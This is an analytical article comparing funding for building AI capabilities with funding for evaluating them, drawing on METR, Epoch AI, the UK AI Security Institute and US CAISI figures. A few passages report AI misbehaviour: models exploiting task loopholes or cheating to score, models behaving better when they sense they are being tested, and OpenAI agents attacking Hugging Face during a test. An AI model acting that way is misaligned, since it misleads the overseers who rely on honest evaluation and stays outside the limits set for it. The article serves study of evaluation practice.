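# Incentives and funding for building AI capabilities compared with evaluating them

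## What building and evaluating AI involve, and what the claim of asymmetry says

Capability work is the research, engineering, data and computing used to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system able to do more. Evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what such a system can do, what it tends to do, or what people could use it for. Developers need both, and so do the governments and customers who have to decide how far to trust a new system. Yet tests have kept falling behind the systems they measure. One explanation is that evaluation lags mainly because it attracts less money, prestige and reward than capability work, and less because of any technical difficulty.

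### Two kinds of work

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how its researchers turn data, human labour, computing and coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) into improvements in what a model can do. A company can then sell access to the model by subscription or by the amount of use.

Evaluation draws on many of the same inputs. Experts write items, each of which is a question or task together with its answer or scoring instructions. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an answer counts as correct. Skilled people attempt the same items to provide a human baseline, and running the model takes computing power. The output is information, which people don't subscribe to as they do to a model. Some evaluations look for abilities, others look for bad behaviour, and others examine a company's safety procedures,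 according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The results can change what a company does. A model that turns out to be good at hacking may get safeguards that make it refuse certain requests, and a model that lies may be released later than planned.

Building and evaluating AI overlap in one respect, because a task with an automatic grader can be used to train a model as well as to test it.

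### How a benchmark gets made

Most published evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a scoring rule that researchers share to compare systems. For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and divided a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. The practical steps are easiest to follow in the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that has published much about how it runs its own suite of tasks. METR reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by how long a skilled human takes.

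The maker of a test first decides what ability to measure and how to turn it into tasks. METR chose software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, partly because the risks it worries about depend on those skills. METR researcher David Rein gave another reason, convenience, in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. A program can check code but can hardly judge whether a short story is any good. Ease of grading therefore shaped the test before anyone had written an item. This matters for construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability or risk its makers claim it measures.

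The next step is creating the tasks, which Rein called the most expensive and difficult part of the work. METR can write them from scratch or adapt real work that someone has already done. Adapting real work gives more confidence that the task resembles an actual job. In one of the harder tasks, the model has to repair a neural network's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its inputs), which are in scrambled order. Machine learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do this decently.

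Checking the items takes longer than an outsider might expect. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Some of the changes only corrected an estimate of how long humans take, but the problem was generally a confusing description, a scoring error, or a loophole that let a model earn points without doing the work. In total, METR changed or removed 68 of the original 170 tasks (40%) after publishing results based on them.

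For the human baseline, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. An ordinary mean would let one very slow person dominate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that counting failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation. Limited human data therefore seems to affect estimates of how capable a model is more than estimates of how fast models are improving. However, the reanalysis could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might distort the trend as well.

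Evaluators run the models only after this preparation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and tune the setup on a small practice set. They then launch six independent runs of each task, around 1,000 in all. This could in theory take a day, but it typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need fixing, and several people have to check the runs that look like cheating.

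Test makers should publish how they built the test, how much of a score is noise, and what the test cannot show. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. Evaluators who work inside a company may not control what they publish. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to study how fast its research was moving. When the report came out in November 2026, Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

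After an evaluation is published, someone has to keep the code working, answer questions and fix errors. METR's January revision also moved the suite onto different software, so METR had to rerun models on both systems to check whether the move had changed the scores. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

Retirement gets the least attention. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers track versions and write a retirement plan when they create the benchmark, and that outside bodies such as government authorities or industry consortia enforce it. Reuel and colleagues included retirement in their benchmark life cycle but set no criteria for it, because they could not assess it for benchmarks still in use.

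### Who makes the tests, and for what

Four kinds of organisation evaluate AI systems. Developers have internal teams, whose results appear in the "system card" that often accompanies a new model, sometimes with little detail on how the team reached them. Academics build benchmarks and study other people's, as in the Stanford paper *BetterBench*. Independent evaluators are not part of the company that built the system. They include non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, and commercial firms such as the consultancy Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Governments also have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models and built Inspect, the open-source software to which METR moved its suite.

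The independent field is small. The head of one advocacy group told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had about 30 people in April 2026, when *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express described it as funded mainly by private philanthropy, with free computing credits from the large AI companies.

People make tests either to show progress or to find danger. A test of progress has to show differences between existing systems, so that a new model can visibly beat an old one. A test for danger has to avoid missing an ability, and its most welcome result may be that it found nothing, which is of little use in promoting a new product.

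One test can serve both purposes, whatever its makers intended. METR (2025) described its capability work as measuring abilities that could lead to loss of control over AI systems, so that companies and governments could track the risk. Yet The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons on METR's chart, and investors study the chart for signs of whether the AI boom will last.

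### Three forms of evaluation lag

Evaluation lag is the gap between what systems can do and what existing tests can reliably measure. It takes three overlapping forms.

The best-known problem is saturation, which happens when leading systems score so high on a benchmark that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen below 100%, because benchmarks contain errors that limit how well a model can score. Rein worked on GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly doctoral level, and by September 2025 he considered it mostly saturated or close to it. When a benchmark saturates, somebody writes a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so each replacement breaks the trend line. METR devised the time horizon partly to avoid this problem, by putting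 easy and hard tasks on one scale based on how long they take humans.

On that scale, a suite may still contain too few long tasks to place the strongest systems. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks take humans longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Locating that point requires both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. When a model completes nearly every task, very little data constrains the curve at long task lengths, so the 50% point could lie almost anywhere beyond the suite's longest tasks.

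This happened to METR in 2026. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, only five run 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the other times are estimates. The previous version had only 14 tasks of that length, but six had measured times.

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributed the wide interval to a shortage of tasks the model could not do. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and it now labels all estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR said the task suite could still have identified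 a much more capable model at that point, but the suite could not have measured how much more capable it was.

In November 2026 METR released an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks, so the count of five applies only to the earlier suite. The new tasks have not solved the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the report on that update, also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which was relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. This is a single task judged by METR's own employees, but it suggests that evaluators cannot yet leave the design of evaluations to the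 systems they test.

Evaluation can also lag because a test's result, however good the test, arrives after the public already has the model. METR warns that its limited capacity may delay measurements until after a release or lead it to skip a model. Its results page, whose log of updates ends in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. Evaluators who get access before release often have to hurry. A staff member at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Companies decide who gets access and for how long, so a test can run late even when its makers are ready.

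### What the claim says

The claim of asymmetry is that evaluation receives less money, prestige and reward than capability work, and that this difference, more than technical difficulty, keeps evaluation behind. The first part is descriptive and the second is causal, so someone could accept every figure about unequal spending and still doubt that equal spending would close the gap.

There are three candidate explanations for why good tests are scarce. The economic one is that too few people have reason to pay for them or to build a career on making them. If that is right, closing the gap at the top of METR's scale would mostly require commissioning more long tasks and hiring more specialists to attempt them.

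According to the technical explanation, some of what matters is hard to measure at almost any level of funding. Lee notes that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with a clear right answer, whereas in a real workplace goals shift and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did a job well. Naam makes a related argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), that mechanical grading selects for cut-and-dried tasks. Anka Reuel, the *BetterBench* researcher, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a single model to a system, and then to many interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result at each step. Models can also tell when someone is testing them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that they can and do behave better under test, and that realistic simulations might help, though it is unclear whether anyone can build them.

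The remaining possibility is that technical difficulty makes evaluation more expensive. Stronger systems have to be tested on longer tasks. Rein noted that such tasks need people with rarer expertise, who charge more and fail more often, and that measuring how long people take would get "pretty expensive" once tasks ran to weeks or months. Money could then buy a good test, but the price would rise with every advance in capability, and "underfunded" and "technically hard" would both describe the same high cost.

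## How much money goes to each side

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August. The ratio is roughly 10,000 to 1, but it is a poor measure of the funding gap because most of those data centres also serve customers, METR is one of several evaluators, and the largest evaluation budgets may be inside the developers, where outsiders can't see them. Narrower comparisons give ratios in the thousands or hundreds to 1, or perhaps 40 to 1 for staff.

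### Spending on capability

Capital spending is the easiest part of the capability side to count, because listed companies announce it to their investors. Tom's Hardware added up four companies' plans for 2026 after their first-quarter results and found a total of $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That total is now slightly low, because two of the companies have since raised their plans. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet expects to spend $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

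Capital spending, though, is far too high as a measure of capability work, because companies can use the same chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions. It also counts the full cost of a machine in the year a company buys it, although the company will use it for several years. On the other hand, it leaves out researchers' salaries and most of the cost of training data.

A better measure would be what developers spend on research, meaning the computing for experiments and training runs plus the pay of the people who design them, but public information about this is much rougher. CNBC (2026) says the leading AI labs have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Some of that money pays for serving customers, and some of those people work in sales or law. Still, these figures cover the companies that build the models and exclude the cloud businesses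 of Amazon and Microsoft.

### Money for evaluation

METR's finances are fairly easy to check because American non-profits have to file public tax returns. Its 2024 return, summarised by the news organisation ProPublica in *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows income of $13,639,155, 99.7% of it from contributions. METR spent $8,234,524, about half of it on pay, and kept the remaining $5.4 million. That surplus exactly equals its net assets at the end of the year, so METR seems to have started 2024 with nothing in its own name. This fits the timing of its split from the Alignment Research Center, where it began. METR announced the split in September 2023 and was still completing the move to a separate non-profit that December. METR's work cost slightly more than it spent, because related organisations paid six of the staff listed on the return a further $458,000 or so.

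The $71 million figure comes from METR, which announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised "commitments of around $71 million" in the previous six months. These are promises to pay, and METR may receive the money over several years. For example, in October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research organisation RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, but its entire income in 2024 was $13.6 million, so at least $3.4 million of the award must have reached its accounts in another year.

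METR's income also understates its resources. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the companies give it free use of their models. An evaluator that had to pay for that access would need a larger budget to do the same work, though METR doesn't say how much larger.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. The department that funds it planned £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). That total of £240 million is less than half of the £558 million the department set aside for the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for physical measurement.

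The government then changed course and in October promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Chancellor included the money in that month's Budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). HM Treasury's announcement did not specify the period the money covers. If it is spread evenly over the three financial years after 2026/27, the institute will have £100 million a year. If it all arrives in one year, that year's budget will triple.

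The American equivalent is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reports that Congress allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI, within at least $55 million for NIST's research on AI and how to measure it. Some of the remaining $45 million presumably supports evaluation too, so CAISI's budget is a low estimate of what the US government spends on it. The same agreement gave NIST as a whole $392 million more than the year before. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress again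 asked for full funding of NIST's AI work.

The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The planned £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's budget, at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. By either estimate, the United States spends much less than Britain on its testing office, though it has most of the leading developers.

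Private investors have started to pay for evaluation as well. Vals AI is a for-profit company whose benchmarks measure how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), announced a $40 million funding round in August at a valuation of $400 million. He reported that revenue had grown to eight times the total for 2025, without giving the amount, and that the number of customers had doubled. CNBC reported that the staff grew from eight to roughly 30 during the year. Not all of the $40 million will go into public tests, because Vals also sells evaluation products, including a new tool that lets customers turn their own code into a private benchmark.

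Grants are harder to add up. METR says its first institutional-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, but METR doesn't publish what each of them gave. The AI Security Institute also supports METR, so adding the institute's budget to METR's income counts some money twice.

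Announcements about "AI safety" can also make evaluation look better funded than it is. HM Treasury's package includes £165 million for biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support the package's new laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats rather than test AI systems. The Budget's £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit is closer to evaluation, since the unit will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. But that money is more for responding to failures than for building tests.

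The table lists the main figures by date. They measure different things, so adding up the last column would not give anyone's total spending.

| Period | Who | What the figure measures | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | |
| 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta | Capital spending | Tom's Hardware | $410 billion |
| 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta | Planned capital spending | Tom's Hardware | About $725 billion, since raised |
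| To October 2026 | Leading AI labs | Money raised | CNBC | Tens of billions of dollars |
| **Evaluation** | | | | |
| 2024 | METR | Income | ProPublica | $13.6 million |
| 2024 | METR | Spending | ProPublica | $8.2 million |
| October 2024 | METR and RAND | Philanthropic award | METR | About $38 million |
| 2025/26 | UK AI Security Institute | Budget | DSIT | £66 million (about $89 million) |
| Fiscal 2026 | US CAISI | Budget | FedScoop | $10 million |
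| 2026/27 | UK AI Security Institute | Planned budget | DSIT | £60 million (about $80 million) |
| Six months to August 2026 | METR | Commitments | METR | About $71 million |
| August 2026 | Vals AI | Investment | Krishnan | $40 million |
| October 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Additional funding, period not stated | HM Treasury | £120 million ($161 million) |

### How the ratio depends on the comparison

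METR's commitments, Vals AI's investment round, CAISI's 2026 budget and the British institute's planned budget for 2026/27 total about $200 million. Using that total instead of METR's commitments alone cuts the ratio of capability to evaluation funding by almost two-thirds. Changing the capability figure affects the ratio even more.

| Capability side | Evaluation side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies, $725 billion | METR's commitments, $71 million | About 10,000 to 1 |
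| Capital spending of the four companies, $725 billion | METR, Vals AI and the two government bodies, $200 million | About 3,600 to 1 |
| A tenth of that capital spending, $72.5 billion | METR, Vals AI and the two government bodies, $200 million | About 360 to 1 |
| Money raised by leading labs, at least $20 billion | METR's commitments, $71 million | At least 280 to 1 |
| Staff of leading labs, at least 2,000 | METR's staff, fewer than 50 | More than 40 to 1 |

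The figure of one tenth only illustrates what happens if research uses a small part of the computing. The $20 billion and the 2,000 people are the lowest numbers that fit CNBC's "tens of billions" and "thousands", so the real ratios are probably higher. The gap in staff still looks much smaller than the gap in money, partly because building models takes enormous amounts of hardware, whereas half of METR's spending in 2024 went on pay. Comparisons of total budgets therefore partly reflect the price of chips.

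Government money can be split much more evenly. The British Budget that gave the AI Security Institute £120 million also put an additional £140 million into the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. This nearly one-to-one ratio is weak evidence about worldwide spending, because private companies pay for most capability work, but it shows that the imbalance comes mainly from private spending.

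None of these ratios shows that evaluation has too little money. Inspecting a bridge costs much less than building it, and nobody thinks the two budgets should match. A more useful question is whether evaluators have as much as they could use well. In late 2025, METR reported that each of its three main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million together. It has since raised commitments of nearly five times that. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described the constraint as talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

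Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, told a House hearing that it would need closer to $100 million, about ten times its current budget. He had proposed an amendment for the larger amount but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

Both numbers are uncertain, because non-profits may ask for what they think donors will give, and a bill's sponsor has reason to want a larger programme. But they suggest that by late 2026 the shortage of money was probably more serious for the US government's testers than for METR.

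### What developers spend on their own tests

These figures exclude what developers spend on testing their own models. Krishnan notes that developers often produce or run new benchmarks themselves, but neither he nor CNBC, in its account of the field, estimates the cost. Anthropic has said it will pay directly for the evaluators Accenture is placing inside Anthropic, but CNBC doesn't give the amount. No developer seems to have published its total spending on internal evaluation.

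Some signs suggest that the total is large. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a test. Business Standard describes hundreds of agents taking part over several days, which would use a lot of computing. Competition for staff is another sign. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the same House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. This is indirect evidence, since companies might hire those people to build models instead.

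All the evaluation money in the public record, $200 million for METR, Vals AI and the two government bodies, is about 0.03% of the four companies' capital spending. If developers devoted computing and staff worth 0.1% of that capital spending to evaluation, they would spend $725 million, more than three times the recorded total. At 1% they would spend $7.25 billion, and the ratio of capital spending to all evaluation spending would fall to about 100 to 1.

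A developer that wanted to publish the figure would first have to decide what to count. Krishnan attributes rapid progress in AI to "hill-climbing", in which researchers repeatedly choose something to measure, find where the model falls short and improve it. Measuring a half-trained model to decide what to train it on next is evaluation, because it finds out what the model can do, but it is also an ordinary part of improving the model. A company could honestly report a very large evaluation budget by including all such measurement, or a small one by counting only its tests for danger. A total would therefore mean little unless the company separated the computing and staff time used to improve models from that used to assess risk.

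The claim of asymmetry depends a good deal on how much developers spend on their own evaluations. If they already spend billions of dollars and their tests still fall behind, a general shortage of money cannot be the main cause, and the technical explanation looks stronger. The claim might still hold for evaluation that outsiders can see and check, because money spent on private tests does not give METR more long tasks or let a government compare models from different companies. If internal spending is small, the economic explanation is considerably stronger, since developers would be neglecting evaluation despite having the models, computing power and staff to do it.

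The public ratios therefore cover only independent evaluation, not the AI industry's total spending on finding out what its systems do.

### Is evaluation funding catching up?

Several evaluators grew very quickly in 2026. METR's $71 million is 5.2 times its contributions for the whole of 2024, and Vals AI's revenue grew eightfold. Both increases are larger in percentage terms than the 77% rise in capital spending. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC he expects an "influx of capital" into the field.

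But METR's growth rate depends on how quickly it receives the money. If the whole $71 million arrives in one year and METR raises nothing else, its income will have grown by about 128% a year since 2024. If the money is spread over two years, the growth rate is about 61% a year, and over three years it is about 32%. On these assumptions, METR's income grows faster than the four companies' capital spending only if the money arrives within about 20 months. The comparison is slightly uneven because it uses two years of growth for METR and one for the companies. METR's most recent tax return covers 2024, so its 2025 income is not available.

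The public budgets grew more slowly. CAISI's stayed at $10 million for three years. The AI Security Institute's planned budget fell by 9% between 2025/26 and 2026/27, before adjusting for inflation. If the extra £120 million raises the institute's budget to £100 million a year, it will be about 52% higher than in 2025/26. That increase would take at least two years and still be smaller than the companies' 77%. If the institute gets the money faster, public funding could grow faster than capital spending for a while. Obernolte's bill would double CAISI's budget. The House science committee has approved the bill unanimously, but it has not become law.

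It is therefore uncertain whether evaluation funding as a whole is growing faster than capability spending. Funding for METR and Vals AI may be growing faster, but funding for the two government bodies was not before October 2026, and developers' internal spending on evaluation could be rising or falling.

METR's faster growth would not close the gap soon. The four companies' planned increase in capital spending for 2026 alone is $315 billion, more than 4,000 times METR's commitments. If METR's income grew by 128% every year and capital spending by 77%, a 10,000 to 1 ratio of capital spending to METR's income would take about nine years to fall to 1,000 to 1. Neither growth rate is likely to last that long.

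Evaluation work may also grow more slowly than its funding. METR had about 30 people in April 2026 and still had fewer than 50 in October, after the new commitments, partly because it has struggled to hire researchers.

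## What an expert-written test item costs

Published prices for a single test item range from about $200 to $7,500. Most cover only one part of the work, usually the writing, so the differences may partly reflect which costs the makers counted. The real price of a working item is higher because some items turn out to contain errors and models learn to solve the rest, sometimes within months.

### What the money pays for

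The clearest prices are for writing the questions. In a job notice titled *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, the non-profit research institute Epoch AI offered people with PhD-level mathematics $300 for the easiest acceptable question and up to $1,000 for the hardest, plus $2,000 a month for full-time work. Epoch expected each full-time author to contribute 30 to 100 questions over four to six months, so the monthly payments add $80 to $400 per question, bringing the total to roughly $380 to $1,400. The notice does not name the benchmark, so Epoch may have paid different rates for FrontierMath, its best-known set of maths problems.

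A job advertisement titled *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* offered $60 to $80 an hour for inventing advanced problems and checking AI-generated solutions. At $80 an hour, a $300 fee pays for less than four hours of work and a $1,000 fee for twelve and a half. In that time the author has to devise a problem whose answer isn't on the internet, solve it, and often write a program as part of the solution.

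Other experts then have to check the problem. Epoch AI expected its question writers to review each other's work and mentioned no separate fee, so the monthly payment presumably covers reviewing too. Thorough checking can cost as much as writing. If two reviewers each spent four hours at $80 an hour, checking one problem would cost $640, about the middle of the range Epoch offered for writing one.

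A human baseline costs even more, because somebody has to solve the problem without knowing the answer. For its FrontierMath competition in March 2025, Epoch AI offered each participant $150 for four and a half hours of work, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool for the best performers. With 40 participants, that would come to $16,000. But a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, so contestants could try only a few. A baseline for the whole benchmark, rather than a small sample, would cost far more.

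The cost of grading depends on the form of the answer. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns a definite mathematical object, and another program compares that object with the correct one. The problems in a newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, are unsolved, so mathematicians have to write a separate program for each problem that can recognise a valid solution. Epoch AI describes producing both the problems and these programs as labour-intensive, and gives mathematicians' pay as its main cost. In July 2026 it dropped two problems because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

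One way to save on both writing and grading is to use existing problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom selected the problems, which are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Nobody had to invent these problems or find their answers in advance, but experts still have to choose them well and translate each one into Lean correctly.

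Somebody also has to recruit the writers, chase the reviewers and keep the project on schedule. Epoch AI advertised a salary of $200,000 a year for a *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* to lead the creation of about 1,000 problems over seven months, in a project separate from FrontierMath. Seven months' salary is about $117,000, or $117 a problem. If a lead on the same salary spent seven months on only 50 very hard problems, the salary would come to about $2,300 a problem. Small, difficult benchmarks therefore have much higher staff costs per item than large ones.

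Secrecy adds work at every stage, because a problem loses much of its value if it reaches a model's training data. Epoch told its question writers not to put questions on Slack, Discord or Google Drive. The cost of this extra work is hard to estimate, and the published fees don't separate it from the cost of writing.

### Prizes and authorship

Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of difficult questions from more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool that paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The first version had 3,000 questions, and the set that Epoch AI describes has 2,500. The prize pool averages $200 per question across those 2,500.

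Most questions earned less than $200. At most 550 of the 2,500 earned cash, so at least 1,950 earned their writers no money. Those writers got co-authorship of the paper, which the organisers offered to anyone with an accepted question. After the prizes had gone, the organisers kept inviting new questions in return for co-authorship alone, so they evidently thought some experts would still contribute. If an accepted question took four hours on average, the full set took 10,000 hours. At the advertised rates for mathematicians, that work would be worth $600,000 to $800,000, which is more than the total prize money.

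The organisers didn't pay for failed attempts, so most of the work of writing questions was unpaid. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and the organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions met this requirement and went to human reviewers, who approved 3,000. That is at least 23 attempts for each accepted question, though some were probably revisions of the same one.

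People with graduate degrees also reviewed each of the 13,000 questions one to three times in the first round. The organisers did not expect them to verify a solution fully if it would take more than five minutes. Even at five minutes a review, the first round would take about 1,100 to 3,250 hours, worth $65,000 to $260,000. That adds $26 to $104 for each question in the final set, for a check that might miss a wrong answer. Spending an hour on each of the 13,000 questions would have cost $780,000 to $1,040,000, more than the prize pool.

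### A reward for defeating a model

Epoch offered a much larger reward for problems in Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, then a recent OpenAI model, could not solve. At $80 an hour, $7,500 would pay for about 94 hours of work.

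Progress was slow, so in May 2025 Epoch brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend. They eventually found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. One of the mathematicians, Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level question in number theory, and it produced a solution in about ten minutes. If Epoch paid the reward for all ten problems, it spent $75,000, an average of $2,500 per mathematician. Mathematicians got no reward for a problem the model solved, however long they had spent preparing it.

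Besides the reward, Epoch AI offered travel stipends for the same event and arranged a panel of judges and an award for the best problem. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, supported the event.

A scheme like this gets more expensive as models improve. The reward was for problems that o4-mini failed, and a stronger model would have solved some of those ten. To collect the same number of problems that the stronger model failed, Epoch would have needed more attempts, and would probably have had to offer more money to get them.

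### Paying people by the hour

METR's costs have a different pattern because its time horizons depend on how long people take to complete tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR used 170 tasks, including 97 from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between about a minute and 30 hours. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour to attempt HCAST tasks, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for success and speed.

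One of the paper's authors said in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselining, plus further money on infrastructure and task bounties. The baselining alone comes to at least $880 for each of the 170 tasks. This average understates the cost of the long tasks, because 66 of the 170 are single steps that take a person no more than 30 seconds. If almost all the money went on the other 104, each cost about $1,440. Witkin counts 563 attempts by 140 people, and METR used 286 of the successful ones for the paper. If the $150,000 covers all the attempts, METR paid about $270 per attempt, or about $520 per attempt used in the paper.

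The author also explained that METR made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive to create. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The author calculated that the error bars should therefore widen by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3, when the task contributor repeated METR's analysis on only the 32 tasks that METR believed were completely private. To halve its error bars, METR would need four times as many tasks, or 680. At the same average cost per task, baselining alone would come to at least $600,000.

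Cheap tasks can help more than that formula suggests. The 66 tasks of less than a minute let METR measure models from before 2023, which fail all the longer tasks. Without those models, the data would cover two years instead of six, and the author estimated that this would make the trend's error bars three times as wide. Including the effect of having fewer tasks, they would be 6.9 times as wide. However, such short tasks can't show how well a model handles a day's work.

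### Was METR's sample good enough?

Witkin mainly complains that METR timed too few people and chose them badly. It had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, often by the same people, and it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. He argues that nobody can generalise from such a group to software engineers, let alone to humans in general. He also thinks the times are too long. People paid by the hour had a reason to work slowly, and they often lacked experience with the task. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

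The pay scheme rewards slowness in some cases. Suppose a task takes four hours on average and pays $100 an hour, plus a success bonus of half the hourly rate for the average time, or $200. A person who succeeds in four hours earns $600, and one who takes five hours earns $700. Only the fastest person gets a further $400 speed bonus. But someone who finishes early loses no pay if they can start another task, so the size of the effect depends on how much work METR had to offer.

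The task contributor suspected an error in the other direction, at least for hard tasks. METR mostly stopped people after eight hours and averaged only the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes people between one and ten hours would get about the same measured time as one that takes them between one and a hundred. METR had to estimate times for tasks that nobody completed. Its main evidence for the contributor's own task was the number of hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and METR paid both of them more if that number was higher. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 for the hard version.

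These criticisms weaken the absolute times much more than the trend. The trend hardly changed when the contributor removed every estimated task, but the remaining times all came from the same pool of people, so this doesn't answer Witkin's objection to the sample. He argues that using experts might shorten the times for long tasks more than for short ones, which would make progress look slower. Timing a different group of engineers would test this. Raising the number of successes from about three per HCAST task to ten would cost METR roughly another $350,000 at its previous average, before any extra pay for specialists.

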